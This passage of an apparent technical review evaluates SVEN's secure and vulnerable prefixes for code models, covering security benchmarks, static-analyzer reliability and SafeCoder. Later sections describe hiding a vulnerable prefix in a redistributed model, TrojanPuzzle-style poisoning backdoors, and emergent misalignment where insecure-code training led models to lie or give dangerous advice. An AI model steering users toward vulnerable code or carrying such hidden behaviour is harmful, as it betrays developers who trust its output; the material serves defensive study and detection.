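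The results for CodeGen-2.7B fit this account. At temperature 0.1, the original model's code tended to be either all secure or all insecure in each scenario. With the secure prefix, the model scored 100% in 16 of the 18 scenarios, including the use-after-free task where the prefix had reduced security at temperature 0.4. The two exceptions were creating a new record and converting numbers to text.

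A user who looks only at the top-ranked completion may see a similar benefit. In tests of an early version of SVEN, He and Vechev ranked the 25 completions by average token probability. With the secure prefix, 89% of the top-ranked completions were secure, compared with 82% of all completions.

### Functional correctness

To check whether the prefixes damaged the models' general coding ability, He and Vechev ran HumanEval with each prefix attached. They tried four temperatures and reported the best score for each value of $k$. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

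| Model | Prefix | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@50 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350M | None | 6.7 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 18.6 |
| | Secure | 6.0 | 10.4 | 15.9 | 19.3 |
| | Vulnerable | 6.8 | 10.7 | 16.3 | 19.3 |
| CodeGen, 2.7B | None | 14.0 | 26.0 | 36.7 | 41.6 |
| | Secure | 11.7 | 24.7 | 35.8 | 41.0 |
| | Vulnerable | 12.5 | 24.0 | 34.6 | 39.8 |
| CodeGen, 6.1B | None | 18.6 | 29.7 | 44.2 | 52.2 |
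| | Secure | 16.9 | 29.4 | 43.1 | 50.9 |
| | Vulnerable | 17.6 | 28.3 | 41.5 | 49.1 |

The secure prefix lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter model's pass@100 by only 0.6 percentage points, so He and Vechev's description of the reductions as slight and acceptable is fair for that measure. Pass@1 fell more, from 14.0% to 11.7%, a loss of about one in six successful attempts. With enough attempts, the model could still solve nearly as many problems, but it was less reliable on any one attempt, which matters more to a programmer who sees a single suggestion.

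HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a difference of 2.3 points is about four problems. But the secure prefix lowered pass@1 at all three model sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation. At every size, it also lowered pass@1 more than the vulnerable prefix did.

HumanEval tests whether a model can write short, self-contained Python functions, while the security scenarios involve databases, web pages and, in C, manual memory management. He and Vechev never ran unit tests on the programs they checked with CodeQL. A model could therefore do well on both measures and still write broken code whenever a task involved security.

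One of their own examples illustrates the risk. When presenting the early version of SVEN, they used code containing these two statements to show how the secure prefix avoids SQL injection:

```python
query = "INSERT INTO user_%s? %s"
query = query % (_escape(username))
```

The code does escape the username, but the text has two `%s` placeholders and the second statement supplies only one value, so Python stops with an error before anything reaches the database. An attacker can't exploit this program, but it is also unusable. It would still count as valid in the security rate because Python can parse it.

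### Small changes to the prompt

Pearce and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt affected the security of the code Copilot wrote for the unsubscribe page. Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev repeated that experiment with CodeGen-2.7B, testing the base prompt and 16 variations. Some variations changed details that should not matter, such as the indentation, the spelling or the named author of the file. Others reworded or removed the comments, asked the model to do the task "in a secure manner", or added a note that an SQL injection had been fixed. The rest changed the surrounding code, for example by switching to another database or adding a function that ran a database command insecurely.

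The original model's security rate varied from prompt to prompt, much as Copilot's had. With the secure prefix, it was 100% for every prompt. Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev suggest that the trained vectors affect the model more strongly than small changes to the prompt's text do.

However, this was an easy case for the prefix. All 17 prompts concern one task, on which the prefix had already scored 100%, and SQL injection is the most common weakness in its training set. The experiment doesn't show how stable the prefix is on tasks where its control is weaker. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) applied other kinds of rewording to SVEN's test scenarios and found that the secure prefix became less effective.

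### Other code models

He and Vechev also trained prefixes for InCoder and SantaCoder. They report that the prefixes controlled security effectively in both models and preserved their HumanEval scores. This suggests that SVEN does not depend on anything specific to CodeGen, although all three model families are transformers of similar age and modest size.

He and Vechev tested InCoder and SantaCoder on fewer weaknesses than CodeGen. SantaCoder had seen too little C and C++ in training and often wrote code that would not compile, so they left out null pointer dereference, use after free and integer overflow for both models. Those weaknesses were among the harder ones for SVEN. With CodeGen-2.7B, the secure prefix had an average security rate of about 84% on the six scenarios covering them and 97% on the other twelve. The results for InCoder and SantaCoder therefore can't be compared directly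 with CodeGen's 92.3%.

### Weaknesses outside the training set

A developer can't collect fixes for every kind of vulnerability, so it matters whether a prefix helps with weaknesses it was not trained on. He and Vechev tested this with CodeGen-2.7B on two more sets of scenarios, one covering the four remaining weaknesses from the Copilot study and the other 13 weaknesses from the SecurityEval benchmark.

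| Test | Scenarios | Original model | With secure prefix | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 trained weaknesses | 18 | 59.1% | 92.3% | 33.2 |
| 4 unseen weaknesses, Copilot study | 12 | 53.4% | 77.1% | 23.7 |
| 13 unseen weaknesses, SecurityEval | 17 | 49.1% | 57.3% | 8.2 |

The four weaknesses from the Copilot study are buffer overflow (CWE-119), deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502), incorrect file permissions (CWE-732) and hard-coded credentials (CWE-798). Some are closer to the prefix's training data than others. CWE-119 is a broad category that includes out-of-bounds reads and writes, both of which are in the training set. Only one of its three scenarios showed a large improvement. In that scenario, the model has to index a fixed array, which is very close to the trained task of checking an array's bounds.

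Deserialization means turning stored text back into a program's data, and an unsafe loading function can let an attacker's text run commands. For files in the YAML format, the secure prefix made the model more likely to call `yaml.safe_load` instead of `yaml.load`. The training set contains no calls to `safe_load`, but it does contain other functions whose names begin with `safe_`. He and Vechev think this is probably why the prefix generalized. If so, some of the benefit depends on programmers giving safe functions recognizable names, and it may not extend to weaknesses whose fixes lack such names.

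CodeQL's deserialization results also need some caution. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a program generated with SVEN that decodes a token from a web request and loads it with `cPickle`, a Python module that can run code hidden in the data. CodeQL reported no vulnerability because it failed to track the attacker's data inside an error-handling block. Another static analyzer, Bandit, and the language model GPT-4o both flagged the program.

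For hard-coded credentials, the original model often wrote the required password directly into the code, while the secure prefix made the model more likely to write code that reads the password from a configuration file. But transfer went wrong in one file-permissions scenario, which asks the model to save a file with restricted access. There, the prefix lowered the security rate by 19.9 percentage points.

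On the SecurityEval weaknesses, the prefix clearly helped in only five of the 17 scenarios: hashing a password, removing a tag from web content, requesting a web address supplied by a user, storing a password in a cookie, and reading an XML file. In the other 12, security stayed close to the original model's level, which He and Vechev attribute to missing examples in the training data.

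## Does the code still work when security and function are tested together?

The code works less often than the security rate suggests. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) checked the same programs for security and function. SVEN's secure prefix raised the security rate by 18 percentage points, but the share of programs that were both secure and functional rose by only 3 points. He and Vechev could not have measured this gap because they ran unit tests on one set of programs and CodeQL on another.

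### How a useless program counts as secure

The analyzer finds nothing to flag in a program that never attempts the risky operation, so the program counts as secure as long as it compiles or parses. One prompt asks for a web page that runs the `ping` command to check whether an address is alive, a task prone to OS command injection. In one completion that Fu and colleagues show, the model with the secure prefix described the command's arguments in comments and never wrote the command, so the function was safe but didn't ping the address.

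A model can score well on security but poorly on security and function together, even without a trained prefix. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports a test of StarCoder2-7B, an open code model, in which a comment stressing security came before the code. The model's security rate was 81.73%, but only 13.73% of its programs were both secure and working.

Separate scores for security and function leave a wide range for the share of programs that are both secure and working. If 60% of a model's programs work and 70% are secure, anywhere from 30% to 60% could be both.

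### Two joint measures

Fu and colleagues introduced two measures that require both properties of the same program. Suppose a model writes these ten programs for one prompt:

| | Secure | Insecure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Does not work | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

If all ten are distinct and parse, the security rate is 70%. Pass@1 is 60%.

Secure-pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ programs, drawn from everything the model wrote, is both working and secure. Let $n$ be the number of programs and $b$ the number with both properties. Then

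$$\text{secure-pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-b}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

Secure@k-pass draws only from the $w$ programs that work, and is the chance that at least one of the $k$ is secure:

$$\text{secure@}k_{\text{pass}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{w-b}{k}}{\binom{w}{k}}\right].$$

In the example, $n = 10$, $w = 6$ and $b = 3$. Secure-pass@1 is therefore 0.3 and secure@1-pass is 0.5. With two draws, the scores rise to $1 - 21/45 = 0.53$ and $1 - 3/15 = 0.8$.

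Secure-pass@1 suits a programmer who accepts a single suggestion unchecked, while secure@1-pass suits one who runs tests first and discards whatever fails. Secure@1-pass still depends partly on the model's general ability, because a prompt scores zero if none of the generated programs works.

### The CodeGuard+ benchmark

To apply these measures, Fu and colleagues built CodeGuard+, a set of 91 Python and C/C++ prompts covering 34 CWEs. They took 31 prompts from the Copilot study by Pearce and colleagues and 60 from SecurityEval, leaving out tasks too open-ended to test.

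They also rewrote the prompts. Some needed a more exact description of the task. For instance, the original unsubscribe prompt didn't define unsubscribing, so they added an instruction to delete the address from the database. In other prompts, they switched to a library that is easier to test or replaced an outdated function.

Each prompt has a unit test. For tasks that change a database or file, the test sets one up and checks the change. For programs that print a result, it checks the output. For some Python tasks, it checks only that the program calls a suitable function with the right arguments. The unit tests don't check security, so an insecure program can pass. Two static analyzers, CodeQL and Sonar, then scan for vulnerabilities, and a program counts as secure only if neither reports one.

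Fu and colleagues tested CodeGen-2.7B with and without the secure prefix that He and Vechev released. They drew ten completions per prompt for each of ten random seeds, and they chose tokens in two ways. Nucleus sampling, the method in SVEN's original tests, draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%. Beam sampling develops 25 partial programs at once and samples which to continue.

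| Sampling | Prefix | Security rate | pass@1 | secure@1-pass | secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | None | 53.65 | 49.89 | 40.86 | 26.07 |
| Nucleus | Secure | 71.91 | 42.95 | 51.80 | 29.14 |
| Beam | None | 54.08 | 61.35 | 37.26 | 33.77 |
| Beam | Secure | 67.42 | 55.24 | 40.84 | 36.30 |

Subtracting secure-pass@1 from pass@1 gives the share of programs that worked but were insecure. With nucleus sampling, the prefix cut this share from 23.8% to 13.8%, a drop of 10 points. But the share of secure, working programs rose by only 3 points, while the share of broken programs rose by 7.

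The value of that trade depends on the user. Programmers usually notice when a program is broken but may miss a vulnerability. Among the programs that worked, the secure share rose from 52% to 68%, which helps people who test code before using it. People who want a usable answer on the first attempt gain little.

The prefix cost CodeGen-2.7B about 14% of its working programs on CodeGuard+, close to its 16% loss on HumanEval.

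Switching the original model from nucleus to beam sampling raised secure-pass@1 by 7.7 points, two and a half times the gain from the prefix.

### Prompts where the result reversed

Some tasks had large losses that don't show up in the averages. Of the 91 prompts, 33 concern the nine weaknesses in SVEN's training set. On 11 of those 33 prompts, the prefix lowered secure-pass@1 by 1 to 74 percentage points, even though the security rate rose or stayed the same.

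The largest was on the unsubscribe page. He and Vechev had measured a security rate of 100% on their version of this task. On the new version, the model with the prefix sometimes wrote this:

```python
# check if the email is in the database
cursor.execute("SELECT?", (email,))
```

The line guards against SQL injection by passing the address separately. The question mark is this database library's placeholder, like `%s` in the earlier example. But the query names no table, so it can't find the subscriber or delete the address. Fu and colleagues found that the prefix made such incomplete queries more common.

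SVEN's training may explain this error, though no experiment has tested this. SQL injection fixes often introduce a placeholder, so the security losses make placeholders more likely, and here the model generated one before the rest of the query. The KL penalty doesn't measure whether a query is complete.

On another task, greeting a user by name, the prefix raised the security rate from 22.8% to 100%. But secure-pass@1 fell from 18% to 4%, so nearly all of the programs rated secure failed the unit test.

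### How far the CodeGuard+ result reaches

Requiring working code explains only part of the difference between SVEN's original results and its results on CodeGuard+. The prefix raised the security rate by 33 points in He and Vechev's main test, but by 18 points on CodeGuard+ even when the code was not required to work. About half of the drop in SVEN's security gain therefore comes from the new prompts and the second analyzer.

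One reason is that 58 of the 91 prompts cover weaknesses outside SVEN's training set. With beam sampling, the prefixed model's secure-pass@1 was 51.09% on the trained weaknesses and 27.88% on the others. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that the prefix doesn't generalize, but they don't give the original model's unconstrained scores for the two groups. The untrained tasks may be harder, and the prefixed model's pass@1 was also lower on those tasks, at 51.88% against 61.15%.

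Rewriting the prompts may also have affected the comparison. Some new prompts import a safe function that the old ones did not mention, which could help the original model and leave the prefix less to improve. The unsubscribe prompt also switched to a database library with a different placeholder. That prompt alone lowered the prefix's average gain by about 0.8 points, so the 3-point gain is sensitive to the choice of tasks.

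The test also used only one small model, which may have been unusually sensitive to the prefix. On HumanEval, the smaller and larger CodeGen models lost only about 10% and 9% of their pass@1 with the prefix. *CoGate* (2026), which presents a later security method, cites the CodeGuard+ result as showing that prefix tuning sacrifices functional correctness. That claim is too broad for evidence from one prefix on one model.

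The prefix's gain looks small beside the scores of newer models. StarCoder2-3B, only slightly larger than CodeGen-2.7B, reached a secure-pass@1 of 38.88% with nucleus sampling and no security training. By October 2026, *SEEK* (2026), a system that retrieves security knowledge for a code model, had reached 77.4% on the benchmark. These figures don't show what a secure prefix would add to a strong model.

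### Joint tests on other models

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) tested SVEN and three other methods on five open models with 1 to 16 billion parameters.

One evaluation used two sets of more than 1,100 Python tasks each, BigCodeBench and SecCodePLT+, and ran both unit tests and three static analyzers on the same programs. On BigCodeBench, SVEN lowered secure-pass@1 relative to the original models.

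The table covers tasks for which the original model wrote a secure, working program. It gives the percentage of these tasks for which SVEN's program was secure but did not work.

| Model | BigCodeBench | SecCodePLT+ |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 69.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 59.5 | 36.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| StarCoder-1B | 68.4 | 21.3 |

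Dai and colleagues also inspected 69 BigCodeBench tasks on which DeepSeek-Coder had written working but insecure code and SVEN's version was secure but broken. In 75% of them, the model had left out the vulnerable code. In another 9%, it had produced junk, such as one repeated word.

These losses are much larger than the one on CodeGuard+, but they are weaker evidence about SVEN's prefixes. He and Vechev had not tuned SVEN for any of these five models, and the best KL weight varies from model to model. Dai and colleagues also classify SVEN as a method that updates a model's weights, which the original prefixes don't do. Their study is therefore better evidence about how well SVEN's training works on new models than about the released prefixes.

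### Reworded prompts and a harder benchmark

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa and colleagues retested the released CodeGen prefixes. They first had GPT-4o reword the comments in SVEN's test prompts, then measured security with CodeQL as before. With the original comments, the 2.7-billion-parameter model had a security rate of 93.7%. Reversing security advice, for example to "disable input validation", lowered the rate by 13 points. Rewriting the comments as a student's informal questions lowered it by 9, and reducing them to one short question lowered it by 2.

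Even after the largest drop, the security rate was about 81%, well above the 59.1% that He and Vechev measured for the original model with ordinary prompts. With the vulnerable prefix, the inverted comments raised the security rate from 35.2% to 46.3%. This suggests that the comments weakened the effect of both prefixes rather than simply making the model's code less secure.

The second part of the study used 67 code-completion tasks from CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark whose unit tests check both function and security. Ten attempts per task should have produced 670 programs, and the table gives SVEN's results as percentages of that number.

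| Comments | Any code produced | Secure (CodeQL) | Secure (Bandit) | Secure (GPT-4o) | Working and secure (unit tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.4 | 66.3 | 61.2 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Inverted | 63.0 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| Student's question | 55.5 | 49.6 | 41.3 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

Tessa and colleagues conclude that CodeQL overestimated SVEN's security more than elevenfold (66.3% versus 5.8%). But much of that gap reflects broken code rather than missed vulnerabilities, because 46.0% of the expected programs could not run.

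They also report a "consensus" score of 7.0% for programs that passed every analyzer and the unit tests. That can't be right, because only 5.8% passed the unit tests, so the unit-test figures are safer to use.

This experiment also doesn't show that the prefix broke the code, because it has no results for CodeGen without a prefix. CodeGen is a weak model, and some of the tests are questionable. In one task, the prompt asks for a function that loads a login token with `cPickle`, but a program that did this would fail the test, because the test supplies a token in JSON, a text format that `cPickle` can't read.

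### How reliable are static analyzers as judges?

All of these joint tests except CodeSecEval's unit tests use static analyzers to decide whether code is secure. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two analyzers with human judgement on 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o. Reviewers checked each program for the one weakness its task targeted and found 39% of the programs vulnerable.

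| Analyzer | Programs judged secure | Vulnerable programs caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 80% | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 60% | 54% | 52% |

Semgrep's total was almost identical to the reviewers' 61%, but only because its missed vulnerabilities and false alarms nearly cancelled out. An accurate total can therefore include many wrong verdicts, which matters for secure-pass@k because it depends on a correct verdict for each working program.

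Static analyzers can do worse on SVEN's own output. Dai and colleagues hand-labelled 42 programs generated by Mistral with SVEN and found 21 vulnerable. CodeQL detected 2 of the 21, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. Language models instead reported too many vulnerabilities. Llama 3.3 flagged all 42 programs, and Qwen2.5 flagged 38.

Missed vulnerabilities make code look safer than it is, but they don't necessarily exaggerate a prefix's benefit. Suppose the prefix cuts the share of insecure programs from 40% to 20%. An analyzer that catches half of them in both cases will report a fall from 20% to 10%, which understates the improvement in percentage points. Missed vulnerabilities exaggerate the benefit only if the prefix shifts the model towards flaws the analyzer is worse at finding.

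When a method uses an analyzer's reports to improve code, the code can trigger fewer alerts without becoming more secure. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on RiskyPy, a set of Python tasks. The methods significantly raised the share of working programs that triggered no alerts in all 12 comparisons, but a separate judge, validated against human labels, confirmed a significant security gain in only 2. SVEN is less exposed to this problem because its prefixes are trained on programmers' fixes, and no analyzer scores the model's output during training.

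In their position paper, Tessa and colleagues argue that analyzers match surface patterns, while security depends on how data moves through a program and what the code is for. This criticism only partly applies to CodeQL, which does trace data, though it can miss some flows. They also call SVEN's secure-pass@1 of 29.14% an upper bound, because more analyzers would find more flaws. Adding analyzers can only lower the measured score, but some of the extra alarms would be false. The added analyzers would also lower the original model's score of 26.07%, so the prefix's advantage could shrink or grow.

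## What can a prefix trained toward vulnerable code do?

SVEN trains a vulnerable prefix alongside the secure one because its contrastive loss needs both. For every changed token, the loss compares the two prefixes' predictions, and the secure prefix learns to differ from the vulnerable one. After training, the prefixes work independently, so a developer who only wants safer code can delete the vulnerable prefix. He and Vechev don't report training a secure prefix alone, so it is unclear how much the secure prefix benefits from being trained with the vulnerable one.

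The vulnerable prefix was also used for adversarial testing, which here means measuring how far a model's security can fall while its code still works.

### How far security fell

In the main test of 18 scenarios, the vulnerable prefix lowered CodeGen-2.7B's security rate from 59.1% to 36.8%, a drop of 22.3 percentage points. The security rate fell by 23.5 points for the 350-million-parameter model and 25.3 points for the 6.1-billion-parameter model. The prefix had little effect on whether the 2.7-billion-parameter model's programs compiled or parsed. An average of 20.5 of the 450 completions per run failed, compared with 20.0 without a prefix. The model's HumanEval scores fell only slightly.

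The effect varied greatly between weaknesses. The table averages the security rates of each weakness's two scenarios, calculated from He and Vechev's program counts for CodeGen-2.7B.

| Weakness | Language | Original model | With vulnerable prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Python | 81% | 1% |
| Path traversal | Python | 78% | 20% |
| Out-of-bounds read | C | 81% | 59% |
| Cross-site scripting | Python | 20% | 0% |
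| Null pointer dereference | C | 15% | 2% |
| OS command injection | Python | 15% | 5% |
| Use after free | C | 96% | 90% |
| Out-of-bounds write | C | 67% | 69% |
| Integer overflow | C | 79% | 86% |

With the prefix, security rates were low for five weaknesses. But for cross-site scripting, null pointer dereference and OS command injection, the original model already wrote insecure code at least 80% of the time, so the prefix could make little difference. SQL injection and path traversal account for about 70% of the overall drop in security rate.

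The drop in security was also much larger in Python than in C. The average security rate fell from 49% to 6% across the eight Python scenarios and from 67% to 61% across the ten C scenarios.

The masks may be part of the reason. A fix for a memory error often only adds lines, such as a check, which leaves the vulnerable version with an empty mask. The contrastive loss still trains the vulnerable prefix to avoid that check, but the prefix has no insecure lines to learn from.

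What the frozen model already writes may matter too. In three of the C scenarios, the original model wrote almost no insecure code, and with the prefix it wrote none. But in a Python task that stores a user's message in a database, the original model wrote a safe query in 11.1 of 11.5 distinct, valid programs per run, while with the prefix, none of the 15.6 had a safe query. The unsafe programs pasted text into the query, a mistake the original model already made, though rarely. This fits the theory that a prefix mostly brings out what a model can already write, although no experiment separates this explanation from the one about masks.

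The vulnerable prefix had less effect on weaknesses outside its training set. It lowered the security rate by 8.7 points, to 44.7%, on the four other weaknesses from the Copilot study and by 4.3 points, to 44.8%, on the 13 from SecurityEval. Both drops are smaller than the secure prefix's gains on the same tests.

Where the prefix did work, rewording the prompt hardly weakened its effect. Across the 17 versions of the unsubscribe prompt, the security rate never rose above 1.6%, even with a comment to do the task "in a secure manner".

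He and Vechev's stated purpose is to find a model's weak points so that developers can protect them. The message-storing task shows why this is useful, because an ordinary evaluation would have rated the model about 97% secure there. The results are less useful as reassurance, because they come from one small training set and one method of attack. This means that 36.8% is not a lower limit, and a scenario that withstood this prefix might not withstand another attack.

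### A hidden prefix

He and Vechev note that the vulnerable prefix could also be used maliciously. An attacker could add it to an open model and redistribute the result, or run a code completion service or plugin with the prefix attached, and users would believe they had an ordinary model.

Users would have little reason to suspect that a prefix was steering the model toward vulnerable code, because the code would usually work and pass functional tests. A single insecure suggestion would be weak evidence of such a prefix, since CodeGen-2.7B writes insecure code about 40% of the time without one.

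People who run a model on their own computers can check it most thoroughly. They can download it from the original developer or compare their copy with the developer's. They have to compare the configuration and loading code as well as the weights, because a prefix leaves the weights unchanged. They can also give their copy and a trusted copy the same text and compare the next-token probabilities, which should agree except for rounding if the software and settings are identical. A prefix would change these probabilities only slightly on neutral code, where the KL penalty limits its effect, but should change them much more where the model chooses between safe and unsafe code.

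Customers of an online service usually see only its output. If they know which model it claims to run, they can send the same security-sensitive tasks to the service and to a trusted copy of that model, then compare the results. On the message-storing task, a handful of completions would probably reveal this prefix. A mixed set of tasks needs a larger sample. With 50 independent programs from each source, a difference between 59% and 37% would be about 2.3 times its standard error. The comparison can't reveal changes in weaknesses that the tasks don't cover, or show what the service will return later. Customers would still need to review the code they accept and scan it with static analyzers, which have limits too.

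### How data poisoning differs

In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data, and the resulting flaw becomes part of the model's weights. He and Vechev compare SVEN with an earlier poisoning attack on code completion, which targeted individual cryptography settings in smaller models. That study did not report whether the poisoned models still wrote working code.

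The two attacks require different kinds of access. Someone using a vulnerable prefix must control the copy of the model or the service that the victim uses, but doesn't need to interfere with the model's original training. A poisoner must tamper with the training data, and then even the developer's official release carries the flaw. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning about 0.1% of the training data can be enough. Removing a prefix restores the original model exactly, while a poisoned model may have no clean version to return to.

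Lee and colleagues also tested whether training toward secure code could counteract poisoning. They used TrojanPuzzle, a published attack that hides triggers in docstrings, the comments that describe what a Python function does. When a trigger appears in the prompt, the poisoned model tends to write vulnerable code. They poisoned the 6-billion-parameter CodeGen model, applied seven lightweight training methods to it, and tested each resulting model on nine prompts for each of four weaknesses. The table gives the number of vulnerable results for three of the methods.

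| Weakness | Poisoned model | Prefix tuning | Prompt tuning | SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SQL injection | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Deserialization of untrusted data | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total (of 36) | 19 | 7 | 7 | 10 |

Prefix tuning and prompt tuning both cut the total from 19 to 7, the best result among the seven methods. Lee and colleagues say both eliminated cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialization, but by their own counts one deserialization case remained after prefix tuning. Neither method helped with SQL injection, although the rise from 3 to 4 cases could easily be chance. SVEN and ordinary prefix tuning differ by three cases, which is also too few to rank them.

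A larger problem is that Lee and colleagues report no results for an unpoisoned model on these 36 prompts. CodeGen writes insecure code even without a trigger, so some of the 19 cases may have had nothing to do with the attack. The training may also have made the model's code safer in general without weakening its response to the triggers. In the same study, prefix tuning reduced the insecure share of the unpoisoned model's compiled programs from 35% to 24% on other prompts. Because these methods leave the weights frozen, whatever the attack changed in them would remain and could take effect again if someone removed the prefix.

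The experiment also shows that functional tests can fail to detect poisoning. The poisoned model's pass@1 on HumanEval was 26.01%, almost identical to the original's 25.98%.

### Could the effects reach beyond code?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a chat model to write insecure code could change its behavior far outside programming. They fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on examples of an assistant answering ordinary coding requests with insecure code and no warning. The resulting models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original study found no such effect when the training code was secure or when the examples presented insecure code as educational.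 *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure-code training made models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families less aligned.

No published study appears to have tested whether a vulnerable prefix has the same effect.

The closest evidence comes from steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activations. A prefix acts through attention, but both can change behavior without changing weights. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Jacob Dunefsky trained four vectors on Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, each to make the model write one harmful piece of code. He then asked the model unrelated questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. The word "surveil" appeared in 2 to 27 of 100 answers to that question, depending on the vector, and in none without steering. He had to add another vector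 to suppress refusals, but that vector alone caused much less misalignment.

The code in this experiment was blatantly malicious, with one snippet deleting every file on the server. Dunefsky saw no sign of the effect with less obviously malicious code, though he calls this only an informal observation and suspects the model was too weak to recognize such code as harmful. SVEN's vulnerable examples are mostly honest mistakes from real projects, so they may be even less likely to have a broad effect.

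Steering vectors can also transfer the effect of fine-tuning on more ordinary insecure code. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code and measured how its activations changed. Adding the average change to the original model's activations made it give coherent answers to many harmful requests it would normally refuse. An earlier experiment, *emergent misalignment on a budget*, only partly reproduced the effect with vectors from a single layer. Both experiments took their vectors from models whose weights had already changed, so neither shows that training a prefix from scratch would find the same direction.

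SVEN's KL penalty might limit any wider effect. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, added a KL penalty while training Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code. The share of misaligned answers to general questions fell from 4.01% to 0.38%. Bad behavior on the coding tasks also fell, from 51.6% to 25.7%. However, they applied the penalty to the same data that taught the insecure code, whereas SVEN exempts the changed tokens from its penalty. SVEN's version should interfere less with learning to write vulnerable code, but it may give less protection against side effects.

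The format of the training data could also limit the effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared datasets with the same content written as either code or advice. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. They also found that misaligned answers became rarer as questions moved further from the training data, as measured by the original model's activations. SVEN trains on bare functions, which are far from everyday conversation. CodeGen would also be a poor subject for such a test because it was never trained to behave as an assistant.

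Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the share rose to 25.0% when the model was instructed to write its answers inside a Python template. A vulnerable prefix could likewise seem harmless in conversation and misbehave when the text looks like code, so a test would need both ordinary questions and code-like prompts.

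## How have masked losses been used without prefixes?

SVEN's masks come from comparing two versions of a program, so they can be used no matter which part of the model is being trained. Later methods apply them while training all of a model's weights or a LoRA adapter (a compact set of weight updates). Because these methods have no pair of prefixes, they need another way to discourage vulnerable code. Most also replace the KL penalty with a different method of protecting the model's general ability.

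### SafeCoder

He and colleagues designed SafeCoder for instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Each security example contains an instruction, a secure program and a vulnerable program. One instruction asks for a function that generates an RSA key. The secure program calls `RSA.generate(bits=2048)`, while the vulnerable one calls `RSA.generate(bits=1024)`, which makes a key too short to be safe. SafeCoder compares the programs token by token, so here the masks select only the number.

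SafeCoder applies SVEN's masked likelihood loss to the secure program, with the instruction $\mathbf{i}$ in place of the property $c$. It applies the same unlikelihood loss as the earlier test of SVEN's objective to the vulnerable program. A changed token with probability $p$ adds $-\log p$ to the loss in the secure program and $-\log(1-p)$ in the vulnerable one. If the model gives `2048` a probability of 0.5 and `1024` a probability of 0.4, these terms are 0.69 and 0.51. Both fall as the model shifts probability from the short key to the long one.

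SafeCoder teaches security and general skills at the same time, mixing ordinary instruction data into its training to keep the model useful. It draws examples at random from a security set and a larger ordinary set. For an ordinary example, it uses the usual likelihood loss on the whole answer. For a security example, the unchanged code adds nothing to the losses. SafeCoder does not use a KL penalty.

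He and colleagues tested SafeCoder on six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. With SafeCoder, 89% to 93% of the models' programs were secure, compared with 59% to 70% after ordinary instruction tuning. Pass@1 on HumanEval fell in all six models, by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, five of the six scored the same or higher.

They also removed parts of the method from two of the models:

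| Training | StarCoder-1B, secure | StarCoder-1B, pass@1 | Phi-2, secure | Phi-2, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 62.9 | 20.4 | 69.9 | 48.3 |
| SafeCoder without masks | 79.9 | 20.1 | 80.3 | 47.1 |
| SafeCoder without unlikelihood loss | 87.0 | 19.3 | 79.0 | 46.7 |
| Full SafeCoder | 92.1 | 19.4 | 90.9 | 46.1 |

Masking raised SafeCoder's security by 12.2 points in StarCoder-1B and 10.6 in Phi-2, but it didn't improve pass@1. This comparison is better evidence for masking than He and Vechev's experiment with program-level masks, because that experiment also removed the KL penalty, while SafeCoder without masks still has its ordinary training data.

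The benefit of masking may not come entirely from focusing on the changed code. The two programs in a pair are identical up to the first change. Without masks, the likelihood loss raises the probability $p$ of each token in this shared text, and the unlikelihood loss lowers it. Their sum, $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, is lowest at $p = 0.5$, so training on the pair would pull the probability of even an obvious closing bracket towards 0.5. Masking only the unlikelihood loss would show how much of the benefit comes from removing this conflict.

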